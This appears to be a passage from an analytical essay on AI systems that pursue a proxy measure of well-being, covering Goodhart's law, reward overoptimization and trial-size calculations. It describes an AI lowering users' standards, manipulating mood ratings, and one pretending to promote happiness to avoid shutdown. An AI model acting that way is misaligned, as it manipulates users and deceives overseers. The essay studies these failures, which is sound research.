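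However, the machine doesn't clearly show the three measures diverging, because people inside it believe that they have written great poems and found love. If a researcher inside the machine gave them a questionnaire, they would probably report high life satisfaction and a strong sense of purpose as well as pleasant feelings. All three scores would mislead anyone who thinks that real achievements matter. Developers who gave their users every standard questionnaire would conclude that the machine was a great success.

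The pill in Hindriks and Douven (2018), *Nozick's experience machine*, separates the measures better. The encyclopedia compares it to amphetamines or cocaine because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone on the pill could feel wonderful while knowing she had lost her job and her friends, so her life satisfaction and sense of purpose might fall while her mood stayed high. This is close to what Soares's AI does with opiates. But about half of the participants would take the pill, so developers might well disagree about whether an AI that handed it out had gone wrong.

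### The best outcome for life satisfaction

People rate their satisfaction with life by comparing their lives with some standard, so an AI could raise the rating by improving their lives or by lowering the standard. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want only what seems possible, so their reported satisfaction can conceal how little they have. Margolis and colleagues mention such "adaptive preferences", a term they take from the philosopher Jon Elster, among the reasons why what people achieve and how they experience their lives can diverge.

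Suppose a user rates her life at 5 out of 10 because she wants to run her own business and has few friends. Helping her start a business and make friends could take years and might fail. Persuading her that ambition is vanity and that solitude suits her might take a few weeks of conversation, and someone who had given up all her standards would rate any life at 10. An AI that searched hard enough for ways to raise her life satisfaction would probably find the second method.

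The other measures wouldn't all change in the same direction. Chronic pain still hurts people who have stopped expecting relief, and someone who no longer wants to change would score low on Ryff's personal growth scale. Margolis and colleagues imagine a monk who whips himself and is completely satisfied with his painful, outwardly unproductive life. But people who expect less are disappointed less often, so lowering their expectations might improve their mood up to a point.

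Lowered expectations fit premise 4 less well than the machine does, because the extreme outcome is an extension of ordinary good advice. Friends and therapists often encourage people to be grateful for what they have. The harm comes from how far and how often the AI does this, so there may be no single reply that a tester would mark as wrong. An AI could therefore go a long way in this direction without seeming strange, which makes the difference easier to miss than premise 4 implies.

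### The best outcome for purpose

An AI that tried to increase people's sense of purpose could convince them that what they do matters enormously, whether or not it does. Yudkowsky describes a mind that feels it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. A milder version needs no new technology. An assistant might persuade each user that their daily tasks were secretly essential to preventing a war. Users would then give high scores when asked whether the things they do are worthwhile.

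A comfortable mission might cheer these users up, while a demanding one could leave them exhausted and afraid. Real purpose can also be painful, as in Margolis and colleagues' example of a creative genius whom everybody loves but who is painfully dissatisfied because she falls far short of what she thinks she could achieve. An AI that pursued only purpose and achievement might try to produce as many such people as possible, and would have no reason to comfort them.

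The eudaimonic measures would also diverge from one another. People who depended on an AI to tell them their purpose in life would score high on purpose but ought to score low on autonomy. Developers would be more likely to notice the problem if their eudaimonic questionnaire covered both than if it asked only whether life felt worthwhile.

Yudkowsky also considers the opposite mistake, an agent with every human value except a concern for conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He isn't sure this is possible. It would be an extreme result of an AI pursuing achievement itself, which some philosophers include in well-being, rather than the feeling of achievement.

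### Scales with a top score

All three kinds of questionnaire have a highest possible answer. Some people already rate their lives at 10 without drugs or manipulation, so an AI that pursued these scores could reach the maximum without taking people out of ordinary life. Once everybody scored 10, it would have nothing more to gain. Carlsmith discusses whether people's selfish desires might similarly "saturate", and asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate too.

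A maximum score limits how high an AI can raise people's ratings, but not the methods it can use. Most people don't rate their lives at 10, and raising them all to 10 by improving their health, work and relationships would be slow and uncertain. Changing how they feel or how they answer might be quicker and more reliable. So although a world where everyone scores 10 doesn't have to be extreme, the easiest ways of reaching it may be.

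### The difference could show early

The simplest reply to the argument is that an AI could reveal that it was pursuing the wrong measure through ordinary advice, without building cells or experience machines. Premise 1 covers only most ordinary choices, and the exceptions are common enough to reveal the difference. Unemployment, long hours and prestigious jobs in lonely cities can all be good by one measure and bad by another. An AI that pursued mood would tell Dolan's friend to leave MediaLand, which takes no more power than a careers adviser has.

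Alexander's own evidence supports this reply. He cites research in which Scandinavian countries rank highest on people's ratings of their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries on reported positive emotions, and African countries on how meaningful people say their lives are. The comparison is extreme in the sense that it picks out the top countries on each measure. But the people in those countries live ordinary lives, and the measures disagree without anyone having optimized strongly for anything.

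Even if mood and life satisfaction conflicted in only one conversation in a hundred, an assistant that had a million conversations a day would encounter 10,000 conflicts daily. Developers who tested it on a few thousand ordinary questions would probably have dozens of these conflicts in their test set without knowing it.

Dung (2023) argues in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* that AI systems already pursue goals their designers didn't intend. His examples are language models that make offensive or confidently false statements and game-playing agents that earn rewards in ways their designers didn't want. He finds that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, which gives developers a reason to look for it, but that it can be hard to detect and predict.

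The second finding counts against the view that the difference would show early. The advice to resign looks normal, and other advisers might give it for good reasons. A tester would have to know which advice best served the friend's life satisfaction, and the friend herself might not know that until a year later. So premise 5 matters more to the argument than premise 4. If developers already examine the right ordinary cases, they don't have to wait for extreme ones.

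### The difference could matter little

Another reply accepts that the difference may stay hidden but denies that this would be a disaster. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, points out that people's values differ somewhat and would probably still differ after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it shaped might be no worse than one shaped by other people. Grace asks whether it would really be a catastrophe if an AI "values satisfaction a smidgen more relative to joy than it should".

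Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's use of the word "fragile". In his examples, a component of human values is missing, whereas an AI that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get every component slightly wrong. Human faces are fragile in his sense too, since a face without a nose looks terrible, but AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

It matters a great deal which of these mistakes an AI makes. Suppose the developers score joy and satisfaction from 0 to 10 and want the AI to maximize their average. An AI that gave satisfaction 55% of the weight and joy 45% could never choose an option more than about 0.9 points worse than the best one available. An AI that gave weight only to satisfaction could choose a much worse option. It would prefer a life with 10 for satisfaction and 0 for joy to one with 9.9 for satisfaction and 10 for joy, although the developers would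 score the first at 5 and the second at 9.95.

Grace's reply is therefore convincing for an AI that has the right measures in slightly wrong proportions, but less convincing for one that pursues one measure in place of another, because such an AI gives the developers' measure no weight. Which of these errors training is more likely to produce is an empirical question.

The comparison with faces has a similar limit. An AI that generates faces imitates the ordinary ones it has seen, but one that searched for the most facelike image by its own standard might produce something no human would recognise as a face. Grace might answer that most useful AI systems won't search like that. She expects many of them to resemble competent employees, who plan how to raise a company's profits but don't look for strange new ways to do it. If she is right, an AI that pursued the wrong measure might never optimize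 strongly enough for premise 4 to matter. Its errors would be limited to ordinary life, where they could still harm people like Dolan's friend.

Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt the most pessimistic arguments. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with life in an experience machine. If any small difference in values leads to a worthless future under strong optimization, Yudkowsky would have to consider these friends nearly as dangerous as a hostile AI. Likewise, people who want to maximize pleasure and people who want to minimize suffering agree about most charity work, but the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than the pessimistic argument implies, though he doesn't claim to have shown where it fails.

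### The difference could stay hidden for good

The argument assumes that strong optimization would eventually expose the wrong measure, but a strong optimizer could also change the people whose answers would expose it. Suppose developers want an assistant to raise life satisfaction and it pursues mood instead. Over many conversations, it might teach users to judge their lives by how they feel. Dolan's friend, for example, might stop caring about prestige, resign and rate her life at 9. Users' satisfaction scores would then rise with their moods, and the assistant would appear in follow-up surveys to be working as intended.

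She might even be right. Dolan thinks she should have gone by her daily experience all along. The objection to the assistant is that it would have moved her towards this view even if the view were wrong, because doing so made her easier to please. We can't tell from her score after the change whether the assistant persuaded her with good reasons or wore her down.

De Brigard's experiment suggests that people's judgments might depend on their current situation. Few people in other studies said they would enter an experience machine, but half of his participants said they would stay in one even if they could leave for a rich life in Monaco. The participants were a small number of students, and their choices were imagined. If people react similarly to real changes, developers who consulted users after an AI had changed their lives would hear more approval than if they had asked beforehand.

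But people's standards don't always adapt. Life satisfaction often stays low for years after people lose their jobs or become severely disabled, despite strong reasons to adapt. An AI that deliberately tried to change people's standards might succeed where time alone doesn't, but probably only with some people. Friends and relatives who didn't use the assistant would keep their old standards and could notice the change. For the difference to stay hidden permanently, the AI would have to influence nearly everyone whose opinion the developers might ask.

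### Developers with no definite measure in mind

The argument compares an AI's measure with the one its developers intended, but the developers may never have chosen one. Alexander imagines a child who learns what happiness is from her parents' examples. They tell her that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in constant pain is sad. Both examples are correct whether happiness means how people feel or how they judge their lives. If somebody later asks her whether a Finn who rates his life highly is happier than a more cheerful Costa Rican, she will have an opinion, but her parents' examples didn't determine it.

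Alexander suggests that two adults who learned the word this way might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean different things. Developers could similarly write "improve users' well-being" in a specification, agree about every example they discuss, and have no shared view about Dolan's friend. On this objection, an AI that pursued mood wouldn't be pursuing the wrong measure, because there was no right one.

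The best reply is that developers can rule out some outcomes before they have fully decided what they want. Developers who can't decide between mood and life satisfaction can still agree that they didn't mean for people to be locked in cells and drugged. Alexander similarly describes wanting to follow several moral principles at once, and finding an outcome repugnant if it perfectly satisfies one but violates another. For developers like him, an AI that pursued any single measure to the extreme would be making a mistake.

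A comment on Alexander's essay proposes putting the competing standards in such cases on a common scale and choosing the option whose worst score is highest. Suppose a drug would give somebody 10 for feelings, 3 for life satisfaction and 0 for purpose, while a better job would give her 7 for each. An AI following this rule would choose the job, because its worst score is 7 and the drug's is 0. The rule would prevent the AI from sacrificing one measure entirely for another, but not from choosing the experience machine, whose occupants might report 10 for everything.

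An indefinite target still makes the difference harder to notice in ordinary cases. If nobody has decided what good advice for Dolan's friend would be, two testers can read the same reply and disagree about whether it is a mistake. The developers might settle the question only after they see an extreme outcome and realize what they cared about. So although this objection weakens the claim that the AI has the wrong measure, it strengthens the claim that developers would notice a problem late.

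### An AI that knows what its developers meant

Soares often hears the objection that a highly capable AI wouldn't drug everyone in the name of happiness, because it would be clever enough to know that nobody meant that. He agrees that such an AI would probably know. He points out that even GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, could explain why pumping isolated people full of opioids shouldn't count as making them happy.

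His reply is that an AI can know what the developers meant without pursuing it. Developers might reward an AI whenever it made people happy and separately teach it what humans mean by happiness. The AI could then understand the human concept accurately but have a goal that differs from it in extreme cases. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI that notices that its goal is not worth pursuing by human standards. It would have no reason to change the goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. Similarly, humans know that evolution favoured ancestors who had more children, and we use contraception anyway.

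The reply shows that knowledge isn't enough, but knowledge might still help. Developers can tell a language model what they want, and training may teach it to act on its understanding of their instructions. As its understanding improved, such an AI would be more likely to pursue what its developers meant. Soares's argument establishes that an AI's goal can differ from its understanding of what its developers want, but not how often this will happen.

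An AI's knowledge could also help developers detect the wrong measure early. They could ask it which choice would do most for the life satisfaction of someone like Dolan's friend, then compare the answer with the advice it gives her. If it predicted that she would be more satisfied staying but still told her to resign, they would have found a discrepancy without any extreme outcome. This works only if the AI answers honestly. Soares also mentions an AI that cares about something else entirely and knows that its developers will shut it down unless it seems to be promoting happiness. The better such an AI understood what they meant, the more easily it could give them the answers they wanted.

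## How the loss grows as optimization gets stronger

When an AI pursues mood instead of life satisfaction, the loss to its users grows as it searches harder for ways to improve their moods. How quickly the loss grows, and whether users end up worse off than before, depends on how the available actions affect each measure. The loss is easiest to calculate when the AI picks from a list of actions.

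### Picking the best of many actions

Suppose the AI considers n possible actions and takes the one that raises the proxy measure most. The number n is its optimization strength. We count each action's effects on the proxy and the target in standard deviations, with zero for the average action. We also assume that the effects are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and an action's expected effect on the target rises in a straight line with its effect on the proxy. The slope of that line is the effect correlation, ρ:

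effect on target = ρ × effect on proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z is a standard normal variable independent of the proxy. The AI's chosen action raises the proxy by E(n) on average, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Because the AI ignores Z, Z averages zero for the chosen action, so the target rises by ρE(n) on average. An AI that pursued the target would have raised it by E(n) on average, so the expected loss from pursuing the proxy is (1 − ρ)E(n).

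| Actions considered (n) | Proxy gain, E(n) | Target gain, ρ = 0.7 | Loss, ρ = 0.7 | Target gain, ρ = 0.95 | Loss, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 | 3.08 | 0.16 |

If the standard deviation of the actions' effects on life satisfaction is 0.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, an AI with ρ = 0.7 that picks from 1,000 actions raises its users' life satisfaction by about 0.45 points, which is about 0.19 less than the best of them would. The gain and the loss both grow slowly with the number of actions. To double its gain from 100 actions, the AI would have to consider about two million.

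In this model, life satisfaction keeps rising as the AI optimizes harder, so developers who check only that measure will see success at every stage. Complaints may even become rarer. With ρ = 0.7, an AI that picks from two actions leaves about a third of users less satisfied than the average action would have. An AI that picks from 1,000 actions does this to about one user in 1,000. The other users still get worse advice than they could have had, but they have no way of knowing it.

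Even weak optimization produces a loss. With ρ = 0.7, the AI misses 30% of the possible gain whether it picks from two actions or 1,000. When there are two actions, about a quarter of the time it picks a different one than an AI pursuing the target would. Developers who knew which advice was best for life satisfaction could therefore find the difference while the AI was still weak.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the "benign" case. It proves that the target keeps rising even if the discrepancy between proxy and target is correlated with the target, provided that the discrepancy varies less than the target does. However, the correlation between proxy and target among the highest-scoring actions falls towards zero. With ρ = 0.7, it is only 0.29 among the top 1% of actions for mood. This fall is weak evidence of harm, because developers who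 studied only the advice their AI gave might conclude that mood had stopped predicting life satisfaction just when the advice was improving life satisfaction more than ever.

All of this assumes that ρ is positive. If ρ is negative, the actions that most improve mood tend to reduce life satisfaction. Life satisfaction then falls as soon as the AI starts to optimize mood, and developers who measure life satisfaction should notice early.

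### Four ways a proxy fails

Real actions may not fit a bell curve and a straight line. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure occurs in the selection model and in Lewis's example of intelligence and wealth. A weekend away might score highest for mood partly because the hotel serves a good breakfast, which does nothing for life satisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant say this failure "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because a Bayesian can discount high scores. But multiplying every score by 0.7 leaves the same action on top, so the discount makes developers' expectations more accurate without changing the advice users get. Discounting improves the choice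 only if some scores deserve a bigger discount than others.

In extremal failure, optimization reaches actions unlike those on which the proxy and the target agreed. The developers may have fitted a simple rule to a narrow range of behavior that doesn't hold outside it. For example, people who see friends three evenings a week might be more satisfied than people who never do, but people who go out every evening might have no time for anything else. The relationship between the proxy and the target can also change abruptly. Someone slightly more cheerful than usual is probably also more satisfied, but someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful while spending their savings and driving away their friends.

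Suppose we add an abrupt change to the selection model. ρ is 0.95, but any action that raises mood by more than 3 standard deviations also does damage that lowers life satisfaction by 5 standard deviations. Only one action in 740 does this, so the overall correlation between effects on mood and effects on life satisfaction falls only to 0.93. An AI that picks from 10 actions chooses a damaging one 1.3% of the time, rising to 13% with 100 actions and 74% with 1,000. Average life satisfaction still rises between 10 and 100 actions, but by 1,000 the AI is making users worse off. *Embedded Agency* points out that such sharp changes make extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

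A causal failure occurs when the AI raises the proxy without affecting the target. If people who sleep well are both more cheerful and more satisfied, an assistant that cheers up tired users with jokes may improve their mood without making them more satisfied. Most crudely, the AI could manipulate the measurement, perhaps by asking for a mood rating right after a joke. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in which informative answers tend to be long, so a language model learns to write longer answers that are no better. Causal failure looks much like regressional failure, and in the selection model it means that ρ is lower than developers think. If a survey led them to assume 0.8 but the effect correlation was really 0.2, they would expect a target gain of 2.01 from selecting among 100 actions but would get 0.50.

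An assistant can make mood a worse proxy for life satisfaction even by improving something that affects both, such as sleep. Once everyone sleeps well, the remaining differences in mood come from other things, which may have less to do with life satisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, after which their scores on two different tests probably correlate less.

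Adversarial failure involves someone else with their own goals. If companies learn that an assistant recommends whatever improves evening moods, they can design products that lift mood just before users rate it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Stronger optimization helps the companies, because an AI that searches a longer list is more likely to find the one product designed to raise the ratings. The AI could also manipulate the proxy itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the regular curves it reports may no longer hold once models are capable of this.

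### Rare actions with very large effects

Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve but much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, where a few people have thousands of times more than most. If a proxy score is the sum of a target effect and a heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score usually comes from an enormous error and an ordinary target effect.

A small change to the selection model shows why this matters. Suppose an action's effect on mood equals its effect on life satisfaction plus something specific to mood. The specific part is zero for 999 actions in 1,000, but for the remaining one, perhaps a euphoric drug, it is 10 standard deviations. The effect correlation is again 0.95. Whenever the AI finds such a drug it will choose it, although the drug is on average no better for life satisfaction than an action picked at random. The table gives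 the target gain for this set of actions, for the jointly normal set with ρ = 0.95, and for the set in which large mood gains do damage:

| Actions considered (n) | Jointly normal | Damage above 3 standard deviations | Rare drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 1.75 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.08 | −0.63 | 1.37 |

At 10 actions, the three sets give similar results, and the set with the drug does best. At 1,000 actions, the set with the drug gives less than half the target gain of the jointly normal set. A true heavy tail would also contain rarer actions with even larger effects on mood, so the target gain would keep shrinking towards zero as the number of actions grew.

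*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases mathematically, assuming that the error is independent of the target. When both follow bell curves, the target keeps rising as optimization gets stronger. When the target lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, which is thicker than a bell curve's, the target rises and then levels off, so further optimization is useless. When the error follows a power law, whose tail is thicker still, the target rises and then falls sharply, back to its value with no optimization.

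El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for how selective an AI can safely be in the heavy-tailed cases. Harm can begin once the AI selects a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the target. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is about 14%, so even picking the best of 10 would be too selective. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no two well-being measures come close to that. But the rule is very cautious for some distributions. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the target a heavy tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, harm appeared only when the AI selected about one in four million options. If the target has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes a better guide at the extremes.

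One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations resembles the problem of well-being. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already consumed. The developers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm, but their test assumes that users' tastes are ten times more resistant to this drift than they are. Across the versions, satisfaction in the test has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that scores best in the test gives the user a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available version would give 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how one wrong assumption about how users change could make a test a very bad guide, even if its results correlate well with true satisfaction.

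Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing a language model for moving far from its original behaviour during training. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this may not help if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can get an arbitrarily high reward by making a few extremely overrated outputs slightly more likely. This barely changes its overall behaviour, so the penalty is tiny, but users get nothing better than the original model gave them. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the target, weakening the penalty lets the target rise without limit.

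Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed, and the researchers think the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the target.

They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, and most well-being scores run from 0 to 10. But that range may be too wide for the bound to help much in practice. If ordinary advice changes mood by a tenth of a point, a drug that adds five points has 50 times the effect, so a search for the highest score would still choose the drug.

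The target can fall below its starting point if the actions with the largest errors are also the most harmful ones. For example, a drug might improve mood so much because it stops people from caring about anything else. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the target falls without limit, although the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed another in which the target falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. So developers can't judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone.

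### Leaving a measure out

An AI that pursues one measure of well-being ignores the others, which may matter more when improving one takes time or money away from another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this mathematically. Their world has several attributes that people care about, such as mood and life satisfaction, and the AI's proxy includes only some of them. They assume that:

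- people always prefer more of every attribute, and the proxy always rises with each attribute it includes;
- resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the AI gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get a higher score.

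Suppose total well-being is mood plus life satisfaction, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that 2^mood + 2^satisfaction can't exceed 20. Someone starts with 2 of each, for a total of 4. An AI that pursues mood can first use the spare resources to raise it to 4, bringing the total to 6. After that, it can raise mood only by reducing satisfaction. It stops when satisfaction has fallen from 2 to 0, which raises mood by only a quarter-point, to about 4.25.

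Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. It concerns the set of states that resources allow, ignoring limits on how low each attribute can fall, and that people rate at or above some level. The set is *compact* here if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If it is compact for every level, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's rating of the outcome below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it is not compact for some level, the guarantee fails. In their example of a recommender system, the attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two attributes the designers choose as the proxy, people eventually end up worse off than at the start.

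Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming) that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if omitted attributes can fall far enough. In the example with mood and satisfaction, adapted from one of Neth's, the person's total ends at 4.25, up from 4. If satisfaction could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy can do harm within such limits. This matters for well-being because a life satisfaction score can't fall below 0.

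Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and any state in which that attribute was at its minimum would be worse than the present. When it holds, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. Someone who began the example with 3 of each would meet the condition, because their total would fall from 6 to 4.25. Most people are probably in a similar position, since their life satisfaction is well above 0 and they would presumably not give all of it up for a better mood.

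The conclusion still depends on mood and satisfaction competing for resources. Often they don't, as with treatment for depression. They might start to compete only after an AI has found everything that improves both, and we can't tell from the theorem how soon that would be. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run.

Neth's most practical suggestion is "chill optimization", in which developers stop as soon as things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. In the example, they would stop at a total of 6. This works only if they notice the decline and the AI lets them switch it off. It would not reduce the loss in the jointly normal model, because the target never declines there.

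### Treating a means as an end

A reward can be nearly right and still lead to the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) imagines an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute, then for longer. The developers learn a reward from experts' choices between transcripts. It gives some credit for the short exercises because they lead to recovery. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so an AI that maximizes this reward might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

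Their mathematical version has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the AI returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the AI has a 1% chance at each step of getting from the ordinary state to the intermediate one. The best policy, which always moves on toward the goal, earns an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is mistakenly 5. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while moving on earns about 1.03. So the AI stays, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that when the goal's reward is large enough and the AI can reach it only rarely, even a slight confusion of means with ends has this result.

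An ordinary training method can cause this confusion. People choose between two situations partly by what they expect to happen next, but the method assumes they judge only what they were shown. In the simplest version, where people compare single steps, Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward reproduces people's expectations about the future instead of what they value for its own sake. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. They also cite an experiment in which an AI playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to fetch a key.

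Measures of well-being could easily be confused in this way, because some are partly means to others. Learning a skill can be frustrating, but people may value it because it leads to a more satisfying career. An assistant that learned to treat this frustration as rewarding could keep users on one beginners' course after another. The severe result has only been proved for the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect it wherever an AI can reach the real goal only rarely but can repeat an unrewarding step towards it indefinitely.

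### Helpful up to a point

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a proxy can be useful to an AI of limited capability and disastrous for a very capable one. The paper compares two AI systems. The first acts without any information about the world or what people want, so it is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. The second understands the world thoroughly but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want, and might rearrange everything to achieve it. A catastrophe is any outcome worse than a threshold set somewhere between the results of these two systems.

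The three researchers then ask how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain for a highly capable AI to stay above the threshold. Their answer is a minimum number of bits:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D

Attainability is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in. If attainability is low, the reward has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible. D is larger when the safety threshold is further above what an unrelated goal would achieve.

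If the threshold is 0.5, an unrelated goal would achieve about 0.01, and attainability is one in a million, then the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which developers could easily supply. The researchers expect real cases to require much more. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

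They also proved what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information developers can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimization at which the AI does better than the harmless baseline, as long as some of the uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others. The law doesn't give developers a way to find this combination, or guarantee that their own proxy has a safe level.

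The information result assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other outcome or, in a second version, about outcomes outside the same group. This assumption fits measures of well-being poorly because mood and life satisfaction tend to go together, so a reward for mood carries information about a vast number of outcomes. The result also applies to a reward that developers fix in advance, and the researchers think updating the reward as the AI acts could reduce the risk.

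### Whether developers would get a warning

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will break down, and concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how far they optimize. The three sets of actions in the earlier table partly support this. Average life satisfaction with 10 actions is almost no help in predicting which set will still be safe with 1,000.

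But developers can look at more than averages. In the set with the rare drug, nearly all the actions would have mood scores below 4, and a few would score around 10. Developers could notice this gap without measuring life satisfaction, and could inspect the high-scoring actions before the AI took any of them. In the set where large mood gains do damage, developers would see nothing unusual in the mood scores, which follow a perfect bell curve. To find the problem, they would have to examine how the highest-scoring actions affect life satisfaction, including actions that the AI isn't yet strong enough to find often. Maier and colleagues are therefore most convincing about sudden changes that developers couldn't detect from the proxy alone.

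| Case | What happens to the target | Warning while optimization is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal effects | Rises, but by less than it could | Yes, if developers know the best available action; none if they only check for improvement |
| Heavy-tailed error | Rises, then stops rising or falls | Possible, from a few extreme proxy scores |
| Abrupt change at high proxy scores | Rises, then drops suddenly | Almost none from average results |
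| Omitted measure | Can rise while resources are spare, then falls | Yes, if developers measure what they left out and the decline is gradual |
| Means treated as an end | Falls to its lowest value once the AI repeats the means | Yes, if even a weak AI finds the repetition and developers track final outcomes |
| Fixed reward and rising capability | Can improve at first, then becomes catastrophic | None guaranteed |

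## How many users a developer would have to follow

To find out whether their AI was pursuing mood instead of life satisfaction, developers could run a randomised trial. They would give some users the current AI and others an AI that pursues life satisfaction, then ask everyone how satisfied they are with their lives. The difference between the groups would probably be small, so the trial would need a lot of users.

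### The calculation

The loss from pursuing the wrong measure is (1 − ρ)E(n), where ρ is the effect correlation and E(n) is how far the best of n actions stands above the average one. That formula counts in standard deviations of the actions' effects, but a trial compares people. To convert it, let s be the standard deviation of the actions' effects on life satisfaction, divided by the standard deviation of life satisfaction between people. The difference the trial has to detect is then

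δ = s(1 − ρ)E(n)

Suppose s is 0.1. The standard deviation between people is about two points on a ten-point scale, so the effects of different actions would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. With N users in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by √(2/N), the standard error. The observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8√(2/N) and solving for N gives

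N = 2 × 2.8² ÷ δ² ≈ 15.7 ÷ δ²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the formula this way. Lehr's *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (1992) rounds 15.7 up to 16 and recommends that statisticians memorise the result. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many users because δ is squared.

| Actions considered (n) | δ, ρ = 0.7 | Users per group, ρ = 0.7 | δ, ρ = 0.95 | Users per group, ρ = 0.95 |
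|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 55,000 | 0.003 | 2,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 7,400 | 0.008 | 265,000 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 2,800 | 0.013 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | 1,700 | 0.016 | 60,000 |

The more strongly an AI optimizes the wrong measure, the easier the problem is to detect. As the AI considers more actions, its users lose more, while the variation between people that obscures the loss stays the same. A developer therefore needs to follow less than a quarter as many users when the AI picks from 1,000 actions as when it picks from 10. When ρ is 0.95, the trial has to be very large, but users lose very little.

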